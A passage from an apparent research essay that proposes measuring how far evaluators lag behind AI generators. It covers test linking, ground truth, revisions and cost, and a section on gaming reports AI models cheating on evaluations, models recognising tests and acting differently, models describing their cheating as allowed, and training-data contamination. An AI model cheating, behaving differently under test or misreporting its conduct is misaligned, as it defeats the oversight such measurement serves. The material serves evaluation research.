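Another objection is that "evaluators" lumps together people, AI models and people with AI help. People with AI help may catch mistakes that they and the AI would each miss alone, or they may trust the AI too much and do worse than they would without it.

Publishing a separate line for each kind of evaluator would deal with both possibilities. Suppose that in the earlier example all three kinds started with a 2-hour horizon. Over the year, unaided experts stayed at 2 hours, AI judges doubled their horizon every 6 months, and experts with AI help doubled theirs every 3:

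| Evaluator | Horizon at the start | Lag at the start | Horizon a year later | Lag a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided experts | 2 hours | 8 months | 2 hours | 20 months |
| AI judges | 2 hours | 8 months | 8 hours | 12 months |
| Experts with AI help | 2 hours | 8 months | 32 hours | 4 months |

The average lag rises from 8 months to 12 because the lag of unaided experts has grown by a year. Experts with AI help have halved theirs, so the average wrongly suggests that evaluators in general are slowly falling behind.

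Different people would also use different lines. A developer that trains its models on AI judges' verdicts would mainly use the line for AI judges, while a hospital whose doctors check AI advice without other tools would need the line for unaided experts.

The line for people with AI help needs the most explanation because its level depends on which AI they use and how well they know it. If the helper is the same model that produced the work, it may miss its own mistakes and give the person checking the work false confidence. The host could test one group with the generator as the helper and another with a model from a different company. If the second group did much better, that would justify plotting the two groups as separate lines.

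## Keeping the series comparable as tasks, models and judges change

A rise in the lag from 10 months in 2027 to 14 months in 2029 would show that evaluators were falling behind only if the host had measured it the same way both times. By 2029, the host will have replaced tasks that became too easy, companies will have withdrawn some of the models, and experts will have left the panels. Any of these changes could move the measured lag by months even if evaluators had got no better or worse. The organisations behind school tests and price indexes have dealt with similar changes for decades and have written detailed accounts of what went wrong.

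### The reading scores of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American students since 1969. In 1986, reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds were far below those of 1984, while 13-year-olds' scores looked normal. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported that NAEP's staff doubted the results, partly because other reading tests had shown no such fall. They considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a test day had upset the students.

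*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control as causes of the fall in reading scores, but could not estimate the effect of several changes to the test itself. According to Rothman's *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (1988), a review panel noted that students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more background questions. Most of the panel thought such changes explained the fall. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, thought the fall was real and pointed to a shift away from teaching phonics.

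NAEP still had both versions of the test, so it investigated further by giving both to samples of students in 1988. Rothman's *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990) reports that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. The larger fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. The analysts still did not fully understand the 1986 results, and NAEP left them out of its trend.

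Reusing old questions was therefore not enough to keep the scores comparable. NAEP's *Context Effects* recommends measuring change with identical test forms, timings and conditions. For an AI judge, the equivalent is keeping the same prompt, tools and answer-length limit. The host can also start a fresh session for each item so earlier items have no influence. People get tired and learn as they go, so the order of items must also stay the same for them.

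### Old tasks beside new ones

The National Center for Education Statistics has run two separate versions of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) since the 1980s. The main one changes with what schools teach. The other measures long-term trends, and the center's *NAEP 1999 Long-Term Trend Technical Analysis Report* (2005) lists seven years between 1984 and 1999 in which students received identical reading booklets.

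A fixed test eventually goes out of date. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, notes that the objectives for NAEP's first mathematics assessment included calculating with a slide rule. NAEP's governing board left science out of the 2004 long-term trend assessment because the questions were seriously out of date. NAEP's main and long-term trend assessments give slightly different trends for the years they both cover.

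AI tasks go out of date much faster, so a lag series probably needs a core of unchanged tasks, or *anchor items*, within a larger suite that the host keeps updating. The anchors should include work that nobody can judge reliably yet. If evaluators' horizons double every six months, evaluators who judge an item correctly 75% of the time today will judge it correctly 97% of the time in two years (using the earlier curve with β = 1). The item will then hardly separate good evaluators from very good ones.

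After the 1986 problem, NAEP's analysts recommended using new items for long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. In a half-yearly lag series, this would delay each new item by six months, which seems worth it to find the faulty ones.

Whenever the suite changes, the host should also run the old and new versions on the same evaluators. NAEP prefers to link two tests through equivalent groups of test-takers, because an item can become easier or harder in a new setting. When NAEP updated its trend assessment in 2004, it used both the old and new procedures, and Haertel reports that the results differed by only a few points. Linking two suites is easier with AI judges, because the same model can take both without carrying anything over from the first. With people, the host could randomly assign half of a panel to each suite.

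### Why one correction factor bends the trend

*Linking* puts results from an old and a new suite on one scale. The obvious way is to find how much the new suite changes horizons on average and multiply all the old figures by that factor.

Suppose a new suite raises evaluator horizons by a factor of 1.5 on average, but by 1.2 for weak judges and 1.8 for strong ones. The host measures the best AI judge each January and switches to the new suite in 2029. The judge of 2027 is weak and the later two are strong. In this invented example, we can see what each would have scored on both suites:

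| | Old suite | New suite | Joined, using a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in January 2027 | 1 hour | 1.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Horizon in January 2028 | 4 hours | 7.2 hours | 6 hours |
| Horizon in January 2029 | 16 hours | 28.8 hours | 28.8 hours |
| Doublings during 2027 | 2 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Doublings during 2028 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 |

Progress is steady on the old suite and slows on the new one, but it appears to speed up in the joined series. The conversion factor of 1.5 is too small for the 2028 judge, so the step to the first unconverted figure looks larger than it is.

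The lag would be wrong too. Suppose the host looks up these horizons in a record of generators on the new suite, where generators' horizons double every four months. The 2027 judge would look 1.3 months closer to the generators than it was, and the 2028 judge 1.1 months further away. The change in the lag over that year would be wrong by about 2.3 months.

Shifts this uneven do happen. In its January 2026 revision, METR lowered GPT-4's horizon but raised GPT-5's.

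The host could instead let the factor depend on the judge's level. A curve through the 2027 and 2028 judges is:

new horizon = 1.2 × (old horizon)^1.29

For a judge with a 2-hour horizon on the old suite, this gives 2.9 hours on the new one, but for the 16-hour judge it gives about 43 hours instead of 28.8. A linking curve is trustworthy only between the weakest and strongest judges run on both suites, and two judges are too few to check its shape even within that range.

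The host may be able to avoid converting hours by calculating the lag on both the old and new suites at the changeover, testing generators and evaluators on the same tasks within each suite. If the new suite stretches generator and evaluator horizons in the same way, the two lags will agree. If the lags are 10 and 11 months, the host can publish both, so readers will know that one month of the change came from the suite.

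### Joining periods as a price index does

The US Consumer Price Index compares prices across years in which people buy different things. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index*, the bureau updates the weights of the goods in its basket every January. It joins the old and new weights at a pivot month, usually the December before. The two baskets don't need to cost the same, because the index multiplies their price changes. If prices rise by 3% with the old basket and then by 5% with the new one, an index that started at 100 reaches 108.15 (100 × 1.03 × 1.05).

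In the invented example, the 2028 judge could serve as the pivot because it was run on both suites. Horizons grew fourfold on the old suite during 2027 and fourfold on the new suite during 2028, or 16-fold in total. The false speed-up disappears because the join uses the 2028 judge's own factor of 1.8 instead of the average.

Chaining is less suitable for finding the lag itself. When converted to hours on the new suite, the chained series puts the 2027 judge at 1.8 hours, although that judge would have scored 1.2 hours on the suite. Looking up 1.8 hours in the generators' record would make the judge's lag 2.3 months too short. The host should therefore use chaining for growth rates, and for levels only when it can no longer run the old judges.

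Errors also build up along a chain. If each link could be off by 10% either way and the errors were independent, a chain of six links could be off by about 25%, or 1.3 months of lag. If every link were 10% too high, the total would be 77% too high, or 3.3 months. But long gaps between updates cause errors too. Until 2002, the bureau changed the weights only about every ten years, and the Washington Statistical Society's *Overview of the Consumer Price* (2014) notes that more frequent updates bring newer goods into the index sooner. For a lag series, replacing part of the suite once a year seems a reasonable compromise.

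When a shop stops selling a product, the bureau's data collector picks the closest replacement. An analyst then treats the two as the same, adjusts for the difference in quality, or estimates the missing price change from other items. A lag series will also lose tasks, for example when a website that a task depends on closes. The host should treat a replacement as the same task only if several evaluators have judged both and done about equally well on each.

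### When companies withdraw models

From the first edition on, the host should save the generators' work, including the files and intermediate steps an evaluator would have seen. With each output, the host should record the model's exact version and release date, its settings and tools, the version of the task, and the correct verdict with its source. Without these details, a later evaluator might judge the output under different conditions, much as NAEP's students took the test under different conditions in 1986.

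Stored outputs allow a fairly direct test of the lag. Suppose an evaluator in 2029 judges outputs from the leading generators of 2026, 2027 and 2028, each working on tasks near the limit of its ability. If the evaluator is reliable on the 2026 and 2027 outputs but not the 2028 ones, the lag is between one and two years. More generators would narrow the range.

Stored work does not help with new tasks, so the host also has to run generators and judges on each new suite while those models are still available. METR ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks, using the old software, before the models became unavailable. Companies usually announce withdrawals in advance, so a host could keep part of a new suite ready to run on models that are about to be withdrawn.

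Keeping one open model as a judge would also help, since the host can run it on its own machines for years. Its accuracy on unchanged anchor items should stay the same apart from random variation, so a larger shift would mean that something else has changed, such as the prompt or the software. The model may soon fall far behind the best judges, but it would still be a useful control.

### When the people change

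People score NAEP's written answers, and the scorers change from one assessment to the next, so NCES mixes old answers in with the new ones. For the 2020 reading test, scorers graded answers that nine-year-olds had written in 2012, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. NAEP also uses answers from earlier years to decide whether new scorers are ready to start.

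NCES sets limits in advance that agreement between scorers has to meet. For items with two or three possible scores, it expects agreement with the earlier scores to be within 8 percent of the agreement between scorers in the earlier assessment. It also expects Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, to be above 0.7. If right and wrong verdicts are equally common, two scorers who guessed would agree half the time. A kappa of 0.7 then means they agree 85% of the time, because (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.7.

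In a lag series, the people who establish ground truth should apply the same standard every year, but the evaluators' verdicts need not stay consistent, because evaluators may improve and the series is meant to measure that. It is hard to tell whether evaluators have improved across the profession or the host happened to recruit better evaluators.

Suppose the old panel judged 72% of a fixed set of outputs correctly and a new panel judges 78% correctly. On the earlier curve, that six-point rise would shorten the lag by nearly 3 months if generators double every four months. If people who served on both panels went from 72% to 73%, most of the difference probably comes from recruitment. Returning members may remember some items, so their gain could be partly memory. The host also needs a lot of data. Even with 1,200 independent verdicts from each panel, the margin of error on the six-point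 difference is about 3.5 points.

How the host picks outputs for re-testing can by itself create a difference in scores. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) finds that, with either human or software scorers, common statistics for comparing old and new scores can mislead unless the researcher reweights the sample.

In an invented case, a generator gets 90% of its tasks right, and two equally good panels each accept 90% of right outputs and reject 90% of wrong ones. The host picks 100 outputs that the old panel accepted and 100 that it rejected. The new panel will accept about 89 of the first hundred and 50 of the second. Its total of 139, compared with the old panel's 100, makes it look far more lenient.

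The host included too many outputs that the old panel had rejected, half of them by mistake, and this distorts the comparison between the two panels. The new panel accepted 89% of the outputs the old panel had accepted and 50% of those it had rejected. The old panel accepted 82% of all outputs, so the two groups should be weighted at 82% and 18%. With those weights, the new panel's acceptance rate is also 82% (0.82 × 89% + 0.18 × 50%).

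### Knowing the right verdict when experts struggle

At the evaluator horizon, a quarter of the evaluators' verdicts are wrong by definition. The host therefore needs a more reliable source for the right ones, and this is probably the hardest part of the whole series. There are four main candidates:

| Source of ground truth | Reach | Cost | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proofs | Mathematics and some software | Low if AI can write the formal proof | Favors work that is easy to formalize |
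| Outcomes known later | Forecasts, experiments, programs in use | Low, but with a long wait | Rewards luck and misses errors that nobody notices |
| Planted errors | Almost any field | Moderate | Errors may be easier to spot than natural ones |
| Slow expert panels | Any field with experts | High | Experts may share a blind spot |

A proof checker is good at confirming correct proofs but less useful for showing that a proof is wrong, because a failed attempt to formalize it may only mean that whoever tried gave up. The host could solve this by planting errors in the ordinary written versions of proofs that have passed the check. It would then have a correct and an incorrect version of each proof and know exactly where they differ.

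The host can also plant errors in legal or medical tasks, but can't be sure that the original had no other mistakes. A planted error may also not fit the text around it. The host could measure how much this matters by comparing how often evaluators catch planted and natural errors in tasks of the same length. But the host only knows about natural errors that somebody has already caught, so the comparison may make natural errors look easier to find than they are.

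Outcomes depend least on expert opinion, but they arrive late, and a bad argument can still lead to a correct prediction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics faces a similar delay with one version of its price index, which needs spending figures that, as Jackman explains, are not available right away. The bureau publishes a first estimate at once, revises it each quarter and issues the final figure about a year after the month in question. A host could similarly publish a preliminary estimate of the lag, based on panels and planted errors, and revise it as outcomes come in.

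Much professional work can be judged only by a panel of experts with plenty of time. Members should first judge alone, because a confident colleague can sway a discussion. Adding members helps if each is usually right. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 90% of the time. But if a persuasive mistake fools most experts, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, and a larger panel would do even worse.

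The host might respond by dropping outputs on which the panel disagrees, as TASTE did when it kept only the pairs that researchers felt sure about. This gives cleaner verdicts, but it removes many of the hardest cases and so makes evaluators look better than they are. The host should at least publish the share of outputs it dropped. If that share rises as tasks get longer, the longest tasks in the suite are probably easier to judge than other work of the same length.

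Even a fairly good source of ground truth can distort the lag. Suppose 10% of the host's verdicts are wrong at random. An evaluator with a true accuracy of a then appears to have an accuracy of:

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

Because of errors in the host's verdicts, the evaluator must be about 81% accurate to appear 75% accurate. With β = 1, it reaches 81% on tasks only 0.6 times as long as its true horizon. If the generators' horizon doubles every four months, the measured lag would be about 3 months too long. The same errors would not change the generators' measured horizon, because a true success rate of 50% would still be measured as 50%. If the host later corrected its verdicts, the measured lag would fall by about 3 months even though no evaluator had improved.

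Mistakes that the panel and the evaluators share make the lag look too short, because evaluators get credit for repeating the panel's errors. This may be the more serious problem, since people with similar training are likely to miss the same things.

The host can measure a panel's error rate by secretly including some machine-checked proofs and planted errors among its cases. If the panel gets 180 of 200 such cases right, roughly 10% of its verdicts on similar work are probably wrong. The estimate may not apply to fields where no such check exists, which are the fields that depend most on panels.

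### A policy for revisions

The host should decide how to handle changes before the first one happens, because any later choice will favor some result. The simplest part is numbering the versions. A new suite or definition would start a new major version, such as 2.0, while corrections and added models would change only the second number. METR keeps the results from its original suite on its website beside the current ones.

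Corrected answer keys should also get a version number. Epoch AI found errors in 40% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, so it released a second version of the benchmark but kept the scores from the first. Epoch's index uses the new score for any model that has both. Models tested only on the first version can therefore stay in the record, and readers can see which scores came from the faulty key.

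The host should give every lag an uncertainty interval and state which sources of error it covers. An interval that reflects only the choice of tasks leaves out mistakes in the ground truth and in the linking. The host should also calculate a separate interval for the change since the last edition. METR's intervals describe how much a horizon might differ with an entirely new set of tasks. Because its two versions share many tasks, these intervals don't directly show how large a difference to expect between them.

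A public log should list every correction with its date, its cause and the values before and after. METR's one-sentence entry for March 2026 gives the date and cause of a correction to its curve fitting, but not the size of the effect. NCES also keeps a scoring history for each NAEP item, which its staff review before scoring the item again. Hosts of a lag series could keep and review a similar history for disputed verdicts.

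The policy also needs a rule for results that look wrong. NAEP delayed its 1986 reading results for months and never added them to the trend. That was probably right, but a host with this freedom could hold back any result it disliked. Edward Haertel, who chaired the review panel, told Rothman that a test does little good if people explain away every surprising result. One solution is to publish a suspicious figure on time with a warning, then run the old and new procedures side by side. If the host can't link the two sets of results, it should start a new trend line, as NCES did when NAEP's writing test moved to computers in 2011.

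All this takes a lot of work. Here is an invented budget for a half-yearly update in one field, where the average task takes four hours and evaluators get a tenth of that time:

| Job | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| New verdicts from unaided and AI-assisted experts | 2 groups × 400 verdicts × 24 minutes | 320 |
| Re-test of stored outputs | 1,200 verdicts × 24 minutes | 480 |
| Ground truth for 100 new outputs | 100 outputs × 3 experts × 4 hours | 1,200 |
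| Running three new AI models | 3 models × 80 hours | 240 |
| Analysis, checking and the log | | 160 |
| Total | | 2,400 |

This would take one person 60 weeks of full-time work, half of it spent establishing ground truth. The 80 hours for each model loosely follow METR's minimum of one or two weeks. In a half-year when the suite changes, having both groups of experts judge the second suite too would add 320 hours.

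The work would also grow with the evaluators' abilities. If their horizon doubled every six months and the host lengthened the tasks to match, the average task would take 32 hours after a year and a half. The same plan would then need 16,400 hours per update, almost seven times as many as now. Machine-checked proofs and planted errors could replace some of the panels' work, but mostly in fields where checking is already easy. In other fields, the host would have to accept wider uncertainty intervals or less frequent updates. NAEP has also updated its trend series less often than planned. Haertel reports that it postponed the trend assessment planned for 2016, mainly for budget reasons, and held the next one in 2020, eight years after the previous one.

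## How the series could be gamed, and what resists it

New tasks, withdrawn models and changing panels can distort a lag without anyone intending it. Once companies and governments care about the number, some will also have reasons to push it up or down. Published AI scores have already gone wrong in four ways that a lag series would also face: test items get into training data, companies publish only their best results, and AI systems cheat on tasks or behave differently because they recognise a test.

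### Test items in the training data

*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software problems, was vulnerable to contamination from the start because its 500 tasks come from 12 public code repositories that many AI developers also use for training. OpenAI stopped using the test in February 2026.

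To test how much models had memorized, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. All three reproduced the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included memorized information that a later version of the software had added this parameter. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the test, and the best published score had risen by 6 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Contamination could therefore have added as much to a score as six months of apparent progress, although OpenAI did not show that memorization explains all 31 solutions.

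The faulty scoring made this worse. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). If no model could pass those 82 legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. Near that limit, a model that has memorized the answers has a large advantage over one that hasn't.

Contamination is a bigger problem for a lag than for a ranking. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 models' results on original questions and on paraphrased versions. Contamination raised scores but rarely changed the models' order. A lag depends on the level an evaluator reaches, so an inflated score would look like months of progress even if every ranking were correct.

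Checking for contamination after training is not a reliable safeguard. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested existing detection methods on reasoning models trained on test questions with worked-out reasoning. This training raised scores a lot, but almost all the methods did little better than random guessing at detecting it.

### Publishing only the best result

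On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Companies could test many variants and make only the highest-scoring one public.

Choosing the best of several noisy scores raises the reported score even if the models are identical. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

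LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated the gain from private testing at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected the gain to shrink to zero as new votes came in. It also objected that a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* used an arbitrary amount of variation between models. The paper reports that simulation's results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

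LMArena also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. They do, but this overlap makes it possible to gain by picking the highest score. LMArena's argument about new votes is stronger, because luck in the early votes fades, but new votes do not remove the advantage of a variant designed to please voters. The software blogger Willison (2025) reproduced an April 2025 statement in which LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference.

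Arena has changed some of its rules. Under the April 2026 policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model that Arena tested before release has a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after release. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and a log of changes to its method. But companies may still test several unreleased variants, and Arena shares each company's results only with that company. Willison's 2025 objection that unpublished scores hide useful information about how well companies are doing still applies.

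The same thing could happen with judges. Suppose an estimate of the lag could be off by three months either way, a standard deviation of about 1.5 months. The best of 10 such estimates is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too favourable. A company that tested 10 copies of the same judge and published only the best result would therefore make the judge look, on average, more than two months closer to the generators than it is.

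### Cheating on the task

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of models that break the rules of its cybersecurity tests or go outside their scope. All five models tried to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
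|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each rate has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is probably real. An AI monitor identified the attempts, and AISI treats the rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often.

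AISI also asked the models about what they had done. Their answers described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes as allowed. A host therefore can't rely on models to report their own cheating.

These are attempts, and AISI does not know of any in its published results that succeeded without its staff noticing. In a lag series, a judge could cheat too, by finding the stored verdict instead of examining the work, which would make evaluators look better than they are.

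### Recognising a test

In December 2026, OpenAI stated in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, as AIAIAI.FYI reported in *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that detects a test may tailor its answers to what the testers seem to want. The statement presents fixed tests as one of several methods, alongside monitoring during training and use, and audits designed to find misbehaviour.

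Anthropic reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 contained signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

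A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being benchmarked can make it cheat much less. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The same mention barely affected its predecessor, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the experiment and calls the results very tentative.

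In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested didn't significantly change its score, but telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong explanation moved the score in the opposite direction from a correct one. So a host can't correct for this gap by subtracting a fixed amount from every test score.

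An AI judge might check work more carefully in a test than in its everyday job, which would make the published lag shorter than the lag in practice. People may also be more careful when they know someone is scoring them. The host could ask organisations that already use a judge to mix test items into its normal work, then compare its accuracy there with its accuracy in the formal test. The organisations would have to cooperate and make sure nobody acted on a planted item.

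### Moving the lag from either side

A benchmark score has one side to inflate. A lag depends on both generators and evaluators, so people can change it through either:

| Action | Effect on the published lag |
|---|---|
| Training a judge on the public items | Shorter |
| Publishing only a judge's best result | Shorter |
| Supplying outputs with obvious mistakes | Shorter |
| Keeping the strongest generator out of the record | Shorter, once evaluators approach its level |
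| Training a generator on the public tasks | Longer, once evaluators approach its level |
| Supplying outputs with unusually well-hidden mistakes | Longer |
| Giving evaluators poor instructions or too little time | Longer |

A small lag would help a developer argue that people can check its models well enough to release them, and would help officials who want to show that existing oversight works. A large lag would help campaigners for slower AI development and organisations seeking money for evaluation research, possibly including the host. A company that sells AI judges might want a large lag overall but a small one for its own product.

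Developers also like to advertise strong generators, which partly offsets any incentive to make the lag look small. If they inflate their generators' scores, the generators will appear to reach each level earlier than they did, and the lag will eventually look longer.

Holding back a generator doesn't distort the measured lag until evaluators reach that generator's horizon. Suppose a company finishes a model with a 32-hour horizon in January 2027 but uses it only internally, and the first public model with that horizon comes out in July 2027. In early 2027, evaluators have a 2-hour horizon, so their lag depends only on when generators reached 2 hours. If evaluators reach 32 hours in July 2028, the public record will show a lag of 12 months, but the true lag will be 18.

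Looking up dates in the record is safer than using the formula based on the two current horizons, which would give a wrong answer immediately. The host should also ask companies when they first used each model internally, and correct the record if they disclose the date later. A record of public models alone would already be incomplete, because OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came from an unreleased model.

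A developer could have a quicker effect by choosing which outputs evaluators see. Suppose evaluators are 75% accurate on a fair sample of four-hour tasks but 80% accurate on a sample whose mistakes are easier to spot. On the earlier curve with β = 1, the easier sample would make the evaluators' horizon look 1.5 times as long and shorten the lag by about 2.3 months. The host can prevent this by running the generators itself and choosing outputs at random, if it has access to the models and can pay for the runs.

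The choice of generator also affects a judge's measured accuracy, because AI judges often favor outputs in their own style or from their own model family, as the review *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct outputs from any generator, but rejects 80% of incorrect outputs from other companies' models and only 60% from its own company's. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, its accuracy is 85% on other companies' outputs and 75% on its own company's. On the same curve, that difference corresponds to almost five months of lag. A developer could raise its judge's measured accuracy by having it tested only on competitors' outputs, then use it to check its own models.

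### What the defences cost

*Held-out tasks*, which the host keeps secret from developers, are the most direct protection against contamination. They are expensive because someone has to write them from scratch. OpenAI cites its own GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

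Keeping tasks secret is also hard when testing a commercial judge, because the host normally has to send the items to the company's computers. The host would need the company to agree not to keep the items or train on them, and couldn't easily check that the company complied. The host can avoid this problem with open models by running them on its own machines.

Rotating the items limits the damage from a leak. The earlier budget pays for ground truth on 100 new outputs every six months, so each item in a set of 400 would stay in use for two years, and three-quarters of the set would carry over from one edition to the next. But after two years none of the original items would be left, and the host would have to link the editions in a chain, in which errors build up. The host could keep a small set of permanent anchor items for people and open models run on its own machines, and give commercial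 judges only the items it plans to retire.

To counter selective reporting, Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every result, including those for private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. The host of a lag series could register each judge before testing and publish the result whatever it is. The Arena already does something similar for public models, since it does not stop tests that have begun.

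Companies may refuse to submit unreleased judges, leaving the series with less to measure. As a compromise, the host could publish the number of private tests and the range of scores without naming the variants. It should also retest the chosen judge on new items, because luck on the first set won't carry over. However, each extra test exposes more of the held-out items.

Using judges from several developers reduces the effect of any one company's bias, but it requires running every item several times. As with expert panels, it helps much less if the judges make the same mistakes. If every model wrongly accepts the same 20% of incorrect outputs, adding judges won't catch them.

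Someone also has to look for cheating, as METR's reviewers do. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, and says this slows its work. If each run took half an hour to read (an invented figure), reading all 2,375 runs in AISI's cheating study would take almost 1,200 hours, half the earlier budget for a complete update. Reading only the roughly 260 runs that the monitor flagged would take about 130 hours.

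The host should also read a random sample of the unflagged runs, because it can't otherwise tell how much cheating its monitor misses. A 10% sample would add about 106 hours. But reviewers can only catch cheating they understand, so as generators improve, this part of the series will depend on the same abilities the series is meant to measure.

### Comparing public and held-out scores

If the host has both public and held-out items, it can use the difference between them to look for contamination. Suppose a company's judge scores 70% on both sets in January. By July it has gained 10 points on the public items and 2 on the held-out ones. All the items in this invented example are four-hour tasks, and generators' horizons double every four months:

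| | Public items | Held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in January | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy in July | 80% | 72% |
| Evaluator horizon in January | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Evaluator horizon in July | 6 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Progress, in months of generator progress | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Change in the lag over six months | +1.3 months | +5.1 months |

The horizons come from the earlier curve with β = 1. The judge seems to have almost kept pace with generators on the public items, but its lag on the held-out items has grown by about five months in half a year. The main published figure should use the held-out items.

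The most likely explanation for the extra 8 points is that the company trained the judge on the public items or something very similar, perhaps by accident. But the difference could also be due to chance. If each of the four scores comes from 400 independent verdicts, the margin of error on the 8-point difference is about 8.7 points. With 1,000 verdicts per score, it would be about 5.5 points. Using the same items in January and July should reduce the error somewhat, because the easy and hard cases would be the same both times.

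The two sets may also contain different kinds of work, and the judge may have improved at only one kind. The host could check this by comparing other judges' gains on the two sets. If those gains were similar, contamination of the first judge would be more likely. If the other judges also improved more on the public items, either the sets differ or the public items have leaked to everyone. The host could then write new public-style items that no developer has seen.

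A large difference between public and held-out scores is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that anyone cheated. For example, Barry thinks Claude Opus 4.6's results on METR's public tasks are legitimate despite such a difference.

### Secrecy and outside checking

Keeping test items secret protects the series from gaming by developers, but it also prevents outsiders from finding the host's mistakes. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro, the test it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, because 731 of the tasks were public. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks and that five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its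 recommendation.

If those tasks had been secret, their flaws might have kept distorting scores for years. Contamination was a smaller problem on this test. OpenAI found some cases, but they were much rarer than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Making SWE-Bench Pro's tasks public therefore seems to have been worth the risk, at least at first. The risk is greater for a long series, because its items have to stay useful for years and developers would have more time to train on them.

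A reasonable compromise would be to keep items secret while they are in use and publish them afterwards, along with the evaluators' verdicts and the evidence for the correct verdicts. With the rotation above, outsiders could check every retired item about two years after its first use. If they found errors, the host would have to revise lags that people had already quoted, but it would know how reliable its verdicts had been.

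The host could also publish a digital fingerprint of each item before using it. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. When the host later published the item, anyone could recalculate the code to confirm that the host had not changed the item or its verdict after seeing the results. The fingerprint would not show whether the verdict was right.

Two years is a long time to wait if the series influences decisions in the meantime. The host could let outside auditors inspect the items still in use and publish their estimate of the error rate. There should be only a few auditors, because anyone who sees the items could leak them, and they should have no ties to the companies whose models the host is testing.

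## Who could host the series

The *host* would run the tests, keep the current items secret, publish the results and correct mistakes, preferably for ten years or more. No one hosts a lag series yet, but several organisations do similar work, and their experience suggests what each kind of host would do well or badly.

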